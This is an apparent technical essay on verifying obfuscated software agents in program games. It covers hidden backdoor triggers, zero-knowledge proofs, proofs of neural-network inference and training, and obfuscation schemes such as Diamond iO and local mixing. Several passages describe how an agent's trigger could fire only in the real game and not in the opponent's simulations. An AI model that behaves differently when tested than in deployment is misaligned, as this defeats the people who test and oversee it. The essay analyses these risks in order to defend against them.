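A trigger gains Alice nothing if Bob can first run her agent on exactly the input it will receive in play. In the basic program game, that input is Bob's own program. If his program sets off a trigger, Bob sees the defection in his test and submits a different program. Fresh random coins don't change this if neither player controls them. If Alice and Bob produce the coins jointly, as in the coin protocol described earlier, a trigger that depends on a particular 128-bit string of coins will almost certainly never fire.

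Cooper and colleagues make a related point about their bots, which receive a shared list of random numbers. A simulated program can't tell how many runs are waiting on its answer, much as players in a repeated game with a random end don't know which round is the last. But this depends on who supplies the list, because every simulation drops at least the first number and only the real run receives the whole list. If Alice wrote the list, she could start it with a secret code and have her agent defect only when it receives the full code, which would happen only in the real game.

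The danger grows when agents have other inputs, such as the time, market prices or messages. Bob can predict the time of play, so he can set the clock to that time in his test. He can't predict prices, but Alice can't set them either, and he could find any trigger common enough to fire by chance by testing many prices. Messages from Alice pose the greatest danger, because she can send her agent a 128-bit code at the moment of play.

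Bob could again put the obfuscated agent inside a short readable program, this time one that passes it only the agreed inputs. If Alice needs to be able to send something, he can limit her to a 20-bit message, which leaves him about a million possibilities to test. Such limits work for a one-shot game. An agent that negotiates in ordinary language needs long messages, so its partners need some other reason to trust it.

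### Proving how the file was made

Christiano and colleagues point out that the defender in their impossibility proof could easily spot the trigger if he knew the secret key the attacker used to build the program. Bob is in a similar position because he doesn't know how Alice made her file. Alice could use a zero-knowledge proof to assure him that the file has no hidden trigger, without revealing her secrets.

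Suppose the seller agent also reads a 128-bit order number, which would give Alice room for a trigger. She and the buyer could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a public obfuscator and a public template: accept an offer if and only if it is at least the supplier's price plus the other costs, and ignore the order number.
2. Alice fills in her 310 and 90, makes the obfuscator's random choices, and sends the buyer the resulting file.
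3. She proves in zero knowledge that she knows two numbers and a set of random choices that turn the template into exactly this file.
4. The buyer checks the proof. The file must behave like the completed template, so no order number can set off a different answer.

The buyer still doesn't learn the 310 from the file. But the proof limits what Alice could be hiding, because it shows that her program follows the template.

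The obfuscator must work correctly for every random choice. If one choice in a million produced a faulty file, Alice could search millions of choices for a fault that suited her. She and the buyer could prevent this by generating the random choices jointly, with only Alice seeing the result.

An owner whose algorithm is secret cannot use a public template. Alice could instead write a formal proof that her source code meets a public specification, then prove in zero knowledge that she has both the source and a valid formal proof. The same evidence could satisfy a bot such as FairBot, which cooperates only when it finds a proof. The specification must cover every input, because a program with a hidden trigger could still pass a million tests.

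Alice could also rely on her past conduct. After each game, the organisers could publish the result under an anonymous token, and she could later prove in zero knowledge that a token with a good record is hers. This protects her privacy, but the record would not reveal a trigger she has saved for one very large deal.

### A checker that runs on encrypted code

Bob may not want to tell Alice what he checks for, because she could then write an agent that passes the check and misbehaves elsewhere. A protocol posted on an online forum in 2018 lets him keep the checker secret. It uses *fully homomorphic encryption*, which allows anyone to compute on encrypted data without the key and get an encrypted result.

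1. Alice encrypts her agent's source code with her own key and sends it to Bob.
2. Bob runs his checker on the encrypted code. The checker outputs 1 if the code looks trustworthy and 0 if it doesn't, and signs the answer with Bob's key. All of this happens under Alice's encryption, so Bob can't read the result.
3. Bob sends the encrypted result to Alice. She decrypts it and makes sure that it contains only a single bit and a signature. If it contained her source code, she would stop here.
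4. She returns the decrypted result. Bob recognises his own signature, which Alice can't forge, and knows that the bit came from his checker.

Commenters on the post raised an objection that the protocol's author accepted. Alice checks the form of the answer but never sees the program that produced it, so Bob can replace the trustworthiness check with any yes-or-no question, such as whether her agent gives in to threats above a certain size, and learn one bit in each round.

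One commenter suspected a worse problem, that once Bob had seen an encrypted 1, he might run further questions on the encrypted code and compare the results himself, without going back to Alice. The author replied that this would fail if the encryption is randomised, because two encryptions of 1 then look different.

The signature could also leak information about Alice's code. Many signature schemes allow several valid signatures on the same message, and Bob could have the checker choose among them according to what the code contains. To prevent this, he could instead pick two long random strings in advance, one for yes and one for no, and publish their hashes. The checker would output one of the strings, and Alice would release it only if its hash matched one of the published hashes. The encryption must also hide what Bob computed, because Alice could otherwise extract the "yes" string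 and return it regardless of the checker's result.

None of this settles the main objection, and the author knew of no way to satisfy both sides about which program had run. In principle, Bob could commit to his checker before he receives the code and prove in zero knowledge that he ran that checker. Alice would still need some assurance that the checker tests for something reasonable. If both sides are willing to make the checker public, they don't need the encryption, because Alice can run the checker herself and prove the result.

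### Whether the code shown is the code that plays

All these methods apply to a particular file, and Alice might play with a different one. She can commit to the file by publishing its hash before the game, but the hash doesn't show which program produced her move. A formal program game avoids this problem because a referee runs the submitted programs, but in ordinary trade Alice's move may come from her own server.

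Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists four kinds of evidence that a server ran the program it promised: trusted hardware, re-execution by someone else, statistical fingerprints of the computation, and cryptographic proof. Only the proof relies on cryptographic assumptions alone, and anyone can check it later without having the program.

Re-execution suits obfuscated agents because Bob already has the file. He can compute the move that Alice's agent should make and compare it with the one she sends. If she has put down a deposit that she loses when the moves differ, cheating is unprofitable. The check requires a program that gives the same output every time. Large neural networks often don't, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on the order in which the machine adds numbers, and one changed word can alter everything after it.

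Bob needs a cryptographic proof when he doesn't have the file, or when the agent used private inputs. By late 2026, such proofs worked for quite large neural networks:

| System | Model | Zero-knowledge? | Reported speed | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Yes | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | No | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB |
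| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token | Yes | 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB |

Solberg's system, Sable, runs on a single graphics processor. Proving an answer takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. To make the computation exactly repeatable, Sable replaces the model with a whole-number version, whose most likely next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. Its proofs reveal a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model entirely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

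An owner who wants to keep an agent's weights secret would need something like FlashProve, which Anthropic built. Solberg notes that its standard proof checks only the single most likely next token. It doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the server has cut short still passes.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method, which takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record of a computation and 12.4 milliseconds to verify a proof. Each proof contains some of the model's weights, so this method too is a poor fit for an owner who wants to keep the model secret.

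These systems show that a particular network produced a particular output. They would stop Alice from swapping her agent for another, but the network she committed to could still contain a trigger, and the move it caused would come with a valid proof. To address that, Alice would have to prove something about how she trained the network. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, the proof operations it covers took 131 seconds on a 512-token challenge, and committing to the weights took roughly another half hour.

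A proof of training would show Bob that Alice followed a stated procedure on data she had committed to. She could still have put a trigger in the labels of that data, although Kaneko's result suggests that Bob could reconstruct it with enough labelled examples. Bob would also want a say in the random numbers before training began, rather than leaving them to Alice, because the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues show that a trainer can tamper in ways that the finished weights barely reveal.

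## What it would take to build obfuscated agents that run each other

As of December 2026, nobody can obfuscate an agent that reads another agent's program, because general-purpose obfuscators are far too slow and accept far too little input. Agents that run each other would also face problems of size and computation that a faster obfuscator wouldn't solve. The papers on obfuscation don't discuss such agents, so the arguments here about size, nesting and simulation in the open are inferences from their results.

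### Two circuits cannot run each other

Most obfuscators work on circuits, which accept inputs of only one length. Suppose Bob's file is N bits long and Alice's agent reads all of it. Each gate merges two wires into one, so her circuit needs at least N − 1 gates for its answer to depend on every bit. Describing a gate takes several bits, because the description has to specify its two input wires and its operation. Alice's file is therefore longer than Bob's. If his agent also read all of her file, his would have to be longer than hers, which is a contradiction. Running a program takes even more gates than reading it, so two circuits can't run each other.

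If Alice gives Bob a small agent to simulate but plays with a larger one that can run his, her two agents can't have the same policy, because the small one can't accept inputs as long as those the large one receives. Bob would learn little from his tests about the program he will face.

### Programs that accept longer inputs

Ordinary programs avoid this problem because a short interpreter can run a program much longer than itself. Cryptographers model such programs as Turing machines and have obfuscators for them. In the 2025 conference paper *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, Jain, Jin and colleagues explain that the obfuscated file doesn't grow with the program's running time. But it does grow with the maximum input length, which the designer has to fix in advance. If each extra bit of input adds at least one bit to the file, Alice's file is again longer than any file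 it accepts, and the same contradiction arises.

The limit comes from how cryptographers prove security. A proof turns any method for telling two obfuscated files apart into an attack on some hard problem. This argument applies only if the two original programs are equivalent, and the proof may need enough time to check this on every input. The number of inputs doubles with each extra bit. For a fixed input length, the designer can choose a security parameter large enough to allow for the extra time, but no parameter is large enough for inputs of unlimited length. Jain, Jin and colleagues call this the "input-size barrier".

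In 2022, Jain and Jin avoided this problem for some pairs of programs. Their obfuscator accepts inputs of any length, and it guarantees that the obfuscated versions of two programs look alike if the programs can be proved equivalent in *PV*, a formal system for reasoning about polynomial-time computation. The security argument can then rely on that proof instead of on checking inputs.

The seller agent would qualify, because a short proof shows that the version with the cost model and the version with only the 400 always give the same output. A trained neural network might not, because even if a simpler program matched it on every input, there might be no way to prove it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some equivalent programs have no proof of equivalence in PV.

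The first constructions of this kind needed iO for circuits that could withstand attackers with nearly exponential computing time. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) needs only iO that withstands polynomial-time attackers, plus other standard assumptions. The puncturing argument for the seller agent's confirmation codes dealt with one refused offer at a time. The paper's technique replaces the values of a hidden random-looking function on all inputs at once, so the security loss isn't multiplied by the number of inputs.

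Jain, Jin and colleagues also consider programs that are mostly public, and their obfuscated file grows only with the secret part. This would suit an agent with a public interpreter for other people's programs and a secret pricing rule. For a large class of programs, the obfuscated version is less than twice the size of the original, and a public random string can replace the padding gates that owners otherwise have to add. The guarantee still covers only programs with a PV proof of equivalence. To remove that condition, they need either a very compact form of witness encryption or very short proofs that are identical no matter who makes them, and both face the same barrier.

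They also describe a version in which everyone shares one long public string and each obfuscated file stays short, however long its inputs are. This doesn't work for agents that read each other, because Alice's agent needs the shared string to run Bob's file. The string has to be at least as long as the longest input or program it supports, so any program or input that contains the string exceeds that limit.

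### Nested runs multiply the cost

Even without the limit on input length, speed would be a problem. If obfuscation makes a program k times slower, everything Alice's obfuscated program does takes k times as long, including its simulation of Bob's program. His program is obfuscated too, so if it simulates hers in turn, that simulation is slower by another factor of k.

When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, each run stops the chain with probability ε, so the chain reaches its nth simulation with probability (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, and that simulation takes k<sup>n</sup> times as long as a single run. If a single run takes time c, the expected total is

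c × (1 + k(1 − ε) + k²(1 − ε)² + k³(1 − ε)³ + …).

With k = 1 this adds up to c/ε, the time taken by the usual 1/ε runs. Once k(1 − ε) reaches 1, the sum is infinite. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, ε has to be below 1/2 for cooperation to be worthwhile, so the agents need an obfuscator that less than doubles the running time. Even with the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which allow ε up to 2/3, k has to stay below 3.

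Even ordinary chains take too long to run, not just the rare cases that can make an average infinite. With ε = 0.1 and k = 1,000, the chain contains at least six nested simulations 53% of the time. If a single run took a microsecond, the sixth simulation would take more than 30,000 years.

A time limit doesn't help much. If the agents defect when time runs out, most chains end in defection. If they cooperate instead, Bob can submit a slow program that defects.

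### Simulating in the open

Alice can avoid most of this cost by moving the heavy work out of the obfuscated program. Sora and Enrico, in *MachinaIO*, a proposal for a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, describe a way to do this that goes back to the first general-purpose candidate obfuscator of 2013. Applied to an agent, it works as follows:

1. Alice encrypts her agent with fully homomorphic encryption and publishes the result.
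2. Bob runs the encrypted agent on an input of his choice and gets an encrypted answer.
3. He produces a *SNARK*, a short and quickly checked proof that he did the computation correctly.
4. A small obfuscated program contains the decryption key. It checks Bob's proof and then decrypts the answer.

Without the check in step 4, Bob could have the program decrypt the agent itself. The obfuscated part only needs to check a proof and decrypt, so it doesn't grow with the agent.

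The same idea removes the circle between two agents that run each other. Alice's agent doesn't need Bob's file. It needs a 256-bit hash that identifies the file, a claim such as "the program with this hash cooperates with mine", and a proof of the claim. The chain of simulations can then run from the bottom up:

1. Alice and Bob jointly generate the random coins for every level of the chain, so that neither can pick coins that suit them.
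2. At the first level where the coins say "stop", an agent cooperates without looking at its opponent.
3. One of the owners runs the agent one level up, gives it that result with a proof, and proves what it answers.
4. They repeat this until they reach the two real agents.

Each agent now runs on its own instead of inside another, so the computation adds up instead of multiplying. With ε = 0.1, a game takes about ten runs and ten proofs on average, whatever k is. The coins and proofs must not show an agent which level it is on, or it could defect only in the real game. If a trusted referee runs the real game, no proofs are needed, because the referee can run each program and pass on its answer.

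Short proofs weaken the guarantee because a false claim usually has valid short proofs too, although nobody can feasibly find one. Two versions of an agent that differ only on false claims are therefore not strictly equivalent, so plain iO doesn't ensure that they look alike once obfuscated. The design needs something closer to ideal obfuscation or to differing-inputs obfuscation, whose existence is in doubt.

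*Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) proposes a single obfuscated program to serve every application on the Ethereum blockchain. Several parties would create it together, and it would be secure if at least one of them were honest. If the design also worked for agents, a whole market could share one obfuscated program. In late 2025 the design still lacked three things: practical proofs about encrypted computation, a practical way to evaluate a pseudorandom function inside the obfuscated program, and a practical way to check a proof there.

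### The construction with the strongest security proof

Vitalik sorts the surviving approaches to obfuscation into roughly three families, which trade speed against how much faith they require in untested assumptions. The slowest and most cautious family includes the construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* proves that iO exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four problems are hard even for attackers with nearly exponential time:

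- Learning with errors (LWE).
- Learning parity with noise, a related problem in which most of the equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong.
- Predicting the output of a generator that stretches a short random string into a longer one, where each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
- A problem about *bilinear groups*, a structure that cryptographers build from elliptic curves.

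Later work dropped LWE, leaving three assumptions. According to *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025), all these versions still need bilinear groups, which a large quantum computer could break.

The running time comes from how the obfuscated program reads its input. Constructions in this family rely on *functional encryption*, where a special key reveals one chosen function of an encrypted message and nothing else. The file starts with an encryption of the program and an empty input. Each decryption produces a new encryption with one more input bit filled in, and the last one produces the program's answer. Every step therefore has to run an encryption algorithm inside a decryption algorithm, which is itself built from several layered kinds of encryption.

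Vitalik puts the running time of such schemes above λ<sup>10</sup>, where λ is the security parameter. At λ = 100, that is more than 10<sup>20</sup> steps, or at least about 3,200 years at a billion steps a second. One hope is that researchers will remove the bottlenecks one by one until a run takes about a day on a powerful graphics processor. That would be fast enough for some uses, but two ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.1 that simulated each other in the open would still need about ten days for a game.

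### Diamond iO

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, address the step that reads the input. Their obfuscated file contains two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. Bob starts with a vector from the file and multiplies it by the matrix that matches each bit of his input. The result encodes his input in a form he can use to run the encrypted program. A final matrix lets him decrypt the answer only if he ran the agreed computation.

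In his slides, Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, shows why simpler designs fail. Each encoding hides the input with a secret vector s and a public matrix. If all inputs shared the same s and the same matrix, Bob could subtract the encodings of two inputs and recover s. If each input had its own matrix, the file would need separate data for each of the 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs of L bits. Diamond iO keeps one public matrix and changes the secret instead:

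s<sub>x</sub> = s · S<sub>1,x₁</sub> · S<sub>2,x₂</sub> · … · S<sub>L,x<sub>L</sub></sub>

Here x₁ to x<sub>L</sub> are the input bits, and each S is a secret matrix for one value of one bit. With 64 input bits, 128 matrices are enough to give each of the 2<sup>64</sup> inputs its own secret.

This works directly only for programs whose outputs look random. A seller's "accept" or "reject" doesn't look random, so the design masks each output with a hash that Bob can remove. The proof then needs the pseudorandom oracle model, which assumes an idealised device that stores keys.

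In the June 2026 version of the paper, Suegami and colleagues estimate that their method makes the input step at least 2<sup>118</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>35</sup>) times faster. The whole computation speeds up by much less, because that step now takes under 10<sup>−31</sup> percent of the running time and decryption takes nearly all the rest. Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, calls the result "planetary" instead of galactic. It is still infeasible, but may be only a few improvements away from working for some uses.

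Early benchmarks are far from what obfuscated agents would need. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about an interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4-bit inputs can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so if it gives yes-or-no answers, a two-byte table of those answers would hide its workings perfectly.

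Even this benchmark covers only part of the scheme. According to Suegami's slides, the 2025 implementation hid a single key instead of a whole program, supported only linear operations on the encrypted data, and skipped the hash that makes ordinary programs look random. The input step worked as designed, but the team couldn't prove its first pseudorandom function secure and warned that its parameters might be too optimistic.

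### The 64-bit goal

*Machina iO*, a roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that hosts the project, set a goal of obfuscating and running a program with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. The aim was to move beyond programs small enough to be replaced by a lookup table. Another version of the roadmap allows a "concrete estimation" of the hardware cost in place of a demonstration.

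There was no public sign by early December that the team had reached 64 bits. Its 2026 posts on PSE's blog include a May series on decryption keys for homomorphic encryption but don't report reaching 64 bits, and in July Vitalik still described the scheme as infeasible.

An input of 64 bits would be enough for some agents. A seller agent that took six numbers from 1 to 1,024 would need 60 bits, and it would have far too many possible inputs to list in a table. But 64 bits hold only eight characters of a rival's code, which is too few for an agent that needs to read that code.

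| Input | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Circuit in the early benchmark | 4 |
| One offer to the seller agent | 10 |
| Goal for 2026 | 64 |
| Hash of a rival's file | 256 |
| The two lines of CliqueBot | 432 |
| A short proof of the kind Diamond iO would check | More than 80,000 |
| The 50-gigabyte file from the early benchmark | 400 billion |

The proof is the biggest obstacle to simulation in the open. Sora and Enrico note that SNARKs based on lattices, the mathematics behind LWE, take more than 10 kilobytes, while their implementation accepts only a few bits of input. The security proof also requires some parameters to grow on the order of 2<sup>L</sup> for an input of L bits, a requirement they plan to ignore until someone builds a product. Smaller parameters don't lead directly to a known attack, but the security proof doesn't cover them.

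### Attacks on the assumptions behind lattice obfuscation

Several lattice-based designs give the user a hint about the secret so that the user can read the final answer. The designer assumes the hint reveals nothing else. *Evasive LWE* is an assumption of this type, and Diamond iO relies on a version of it.

Let B be a public matrix, S a secret one, and E a matrix of small errors, with all arithmetic modulo a large odd number q. Under ordinary LWE, SB + E looks random. To let Bob approximate SP for another matrix P, the designer gives him a matrix K of small numbers such that BK = P. Bob computes (SB + E)K = SP + EK, which is close to SP because EK is small. Evasive LWE assumes that K is safe to publish if SB + E and SP plus fresh errors both look random to Bob. In the *private-coin* version, the random choices behind S and P stay secret, but Bob may receive some information about them.

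Jain, Mathialagan and colleagues, in *Simple and General Counterexamples to Evasive LWE*, found notes that defeat every variant of the private-coin assumption:

1. The notes are SP − 2T, where T is a matrix of random whole numbers from 0 to about q/2.
2. Without K, the random T hides SP, so the condition for publishing K holds.
3. With K, Bob subtracts the notes from his product and gets EK + 2T.
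4. The entries of EK are small, so the sum almost never wraps around q. Since 2T is even, the odd and even entries of the result follow the pattern of EK.
5. Bob knows K, so he can check whether that pattern is a combination of K's rows. It always is if he started from SB + E, and almost never is if he started from a random matrix.

A real obfuscator wouldn't publish such notes, so the attack shows that the assumption fails in general but doesn't break a particular scheme. Other attacks came closer to actual designs. In *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*, Agrawal, Modi and colleagues (2025) attacked the versions of the assumption behind two recent obfuscators for programs with random-looking outputs, though the designers of one had already refined their assumption. They also found the first attacks on the public-coin versions, which cryptographers had considered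 safer, although one of these attacks needs unnatural parameters.

Suegami addresses this in Diamond iO by adding a rounding step or requiring an honestly designed pseudorandom function inside the scheme. The 2026 version of the paper still relies on private-coin evasive LWE and on a new assumption called all-product LWE. An owner who used Diamond iO would have to assume that the known attacks don't extend to it.

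Hsieh and colleagues reported attacks or counterexamples for all earlier assumptions that build iO from LWE with hints, and proposed a replacement. Their hint is a random *opening* of an encryption of zero, a set of random choices that would produce the encryption. On its own, the hint looks like pure noise. It also satisfies its equation exactly, whereas BK = P gave Bob the leftover errors EK, which the attacks exploited. An attack would therefore have to combine the hint with the encrypted data in some new way. This argument supports the new assumption, but cryptographers have had little time to test it.

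*Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) shows that anyone who can obfuscate pseudorandom functions securely, in a sense the paper defines, can obfuscate every circuit, as long as the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard. Researchers could therefore concentrate on obfuscating this one simple kind of program.

AI models have already found weaknesses in other cryptography. *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (SC Media, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found a way to recover the secret key of HAWK-256, a challenge version of a lattice signature scheme, and made an attack on a shortened form of the AES cipher 200 to 800 times faster. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports that AI agents found flaws in eight published constructions, each one level above the underlying assumption.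 Another Anthropic model found a quantum attack on lattice encryption standards, but it poses no immediate threat, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). In December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed further weaknesses in unnamed algorithms, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). None of these reports describes a break of an assumption behind iO, so the risk that AI will find one is still speculative.

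### Local mixing

The third family does without hard mathematical problems. Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, describes how *local mixing* turns a circuit into one that does the same thing but is meant to be impossible to follow:

1. The obfuscator rewrites the circuit with reversible gates, which can run backwards as well as forwards. Each gate reads two wires and flips a third unless the first is 0 and the second is 1.
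2. It hardens the circuit, so that nobody can learn anything by running it in reverse or by feeding unexpected values into its helper wires.
3. It replaces parts of the circuit with larger gadgets that make up for weaknesses in the mixing.
4. It adds many useless gates, shuffles the order, and repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for different groups that do the same job.

Reversible gates suit this process because they never destroy information, so a long random chain of them can behave like a good cipher. An AND gate gives the same output for 00, 01 and 10, and a long random chain of such gates ends up with only a few possible results. Making a circuit reversible also makes it larger. In Vitalik's example, an adder for two-bit numbers grows from 8 gates to 16 before the mixing starts.

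No proof reduces the security of local mixing to a well-studied problem. Its designers hope it will earn trust as hash functions did, through years of failed attacks, and they hope to speed this up with AI. Vitalik calls it a "wild and risky bet" and points to the many failed attempts to hide keys inside readable programs. A break would expose every file already in circulation, and an agent's owner can't recall copies from a rival's machine.

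### Obfuscation with a protected chip

A small piece of trusted hardware makes the problem much easier. *HardCODE* (Saha, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) assumes a tamper-proof device that stores one secret key of fixed size, and uses it to achieve iO for all polynomial-size circuits, if one-way functions exist and the building blocks of common ciphers are as strong as cryptographers believe. The implementation uses a hardware security module, a device banks use to guard keys, and parts of the lightweight cipher PRESENT.

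Saha and colleagues report very small overheads and call their work the first practical demonstration of iO. They obfuscated C-17, a standard test circuit with five inputs and six gates. It has only 32 possible input combinations, so a table could also replace this demonstration, although the method isn't limited to small circuits.

The device has less to protect than an enclave, because it guards one key instead of a whole running program. But Bob would hold the device, and attackers have repeatedly broken chips they had physical access to. The device also complicates mutual simulation, because Alice's agent couldn't run Bob's from the file alone and would have to call his device mid-run. Two such agents would need both devices connected to the same machine, or proofs of each device's outputs.

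### Ordinary code scrambling

Software companies have scrambled their code for decades, often to stop customers from modifying games. A scrambler gives variables meaningless names, inserts code that does nothing, splits constants into pieces and breaks up the order of steps. Vitalik compares the method to the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, and says it "regularly gets broken".

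A scrambler could replace the seller agent's 310 with a long calculation that produces it, but the program has to carry out that calculation whenever it runs. A buyer who steps through a run with a debugger will see 310 and 90 appear in memory before the program adds them. With iO, by contrast, watching the file run reveals no more than reading it.

AI makes this kind of analysis easier, since a model can read a scrambled program, write a clean version and check it by running both on thousands of inputs. The evidence on how well models cope with scrambled code is narrow. In the open-source games experiment, o4-mini lost little accuracy, but the scrambling changed only comments and names, and the questions covered behaviour, not hidden constants. The result doesn't show how well a model would undo heavier scrambling.

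Scrambling avoids the obstacles to mutual simulation, because scrambled agents are ordinary programs that accept inputs of any length and can launch each other as separate processes at normal speed. Two ε-grounded FairBots could therefore play today with their code scrambled, and each nested simulation would add to the total running time instead of multiplying it. Their secrets would last only until someone unscrambled the code. That may be long enough to protect a reserve price that changes every week, but not a cost model that stays the same for years.
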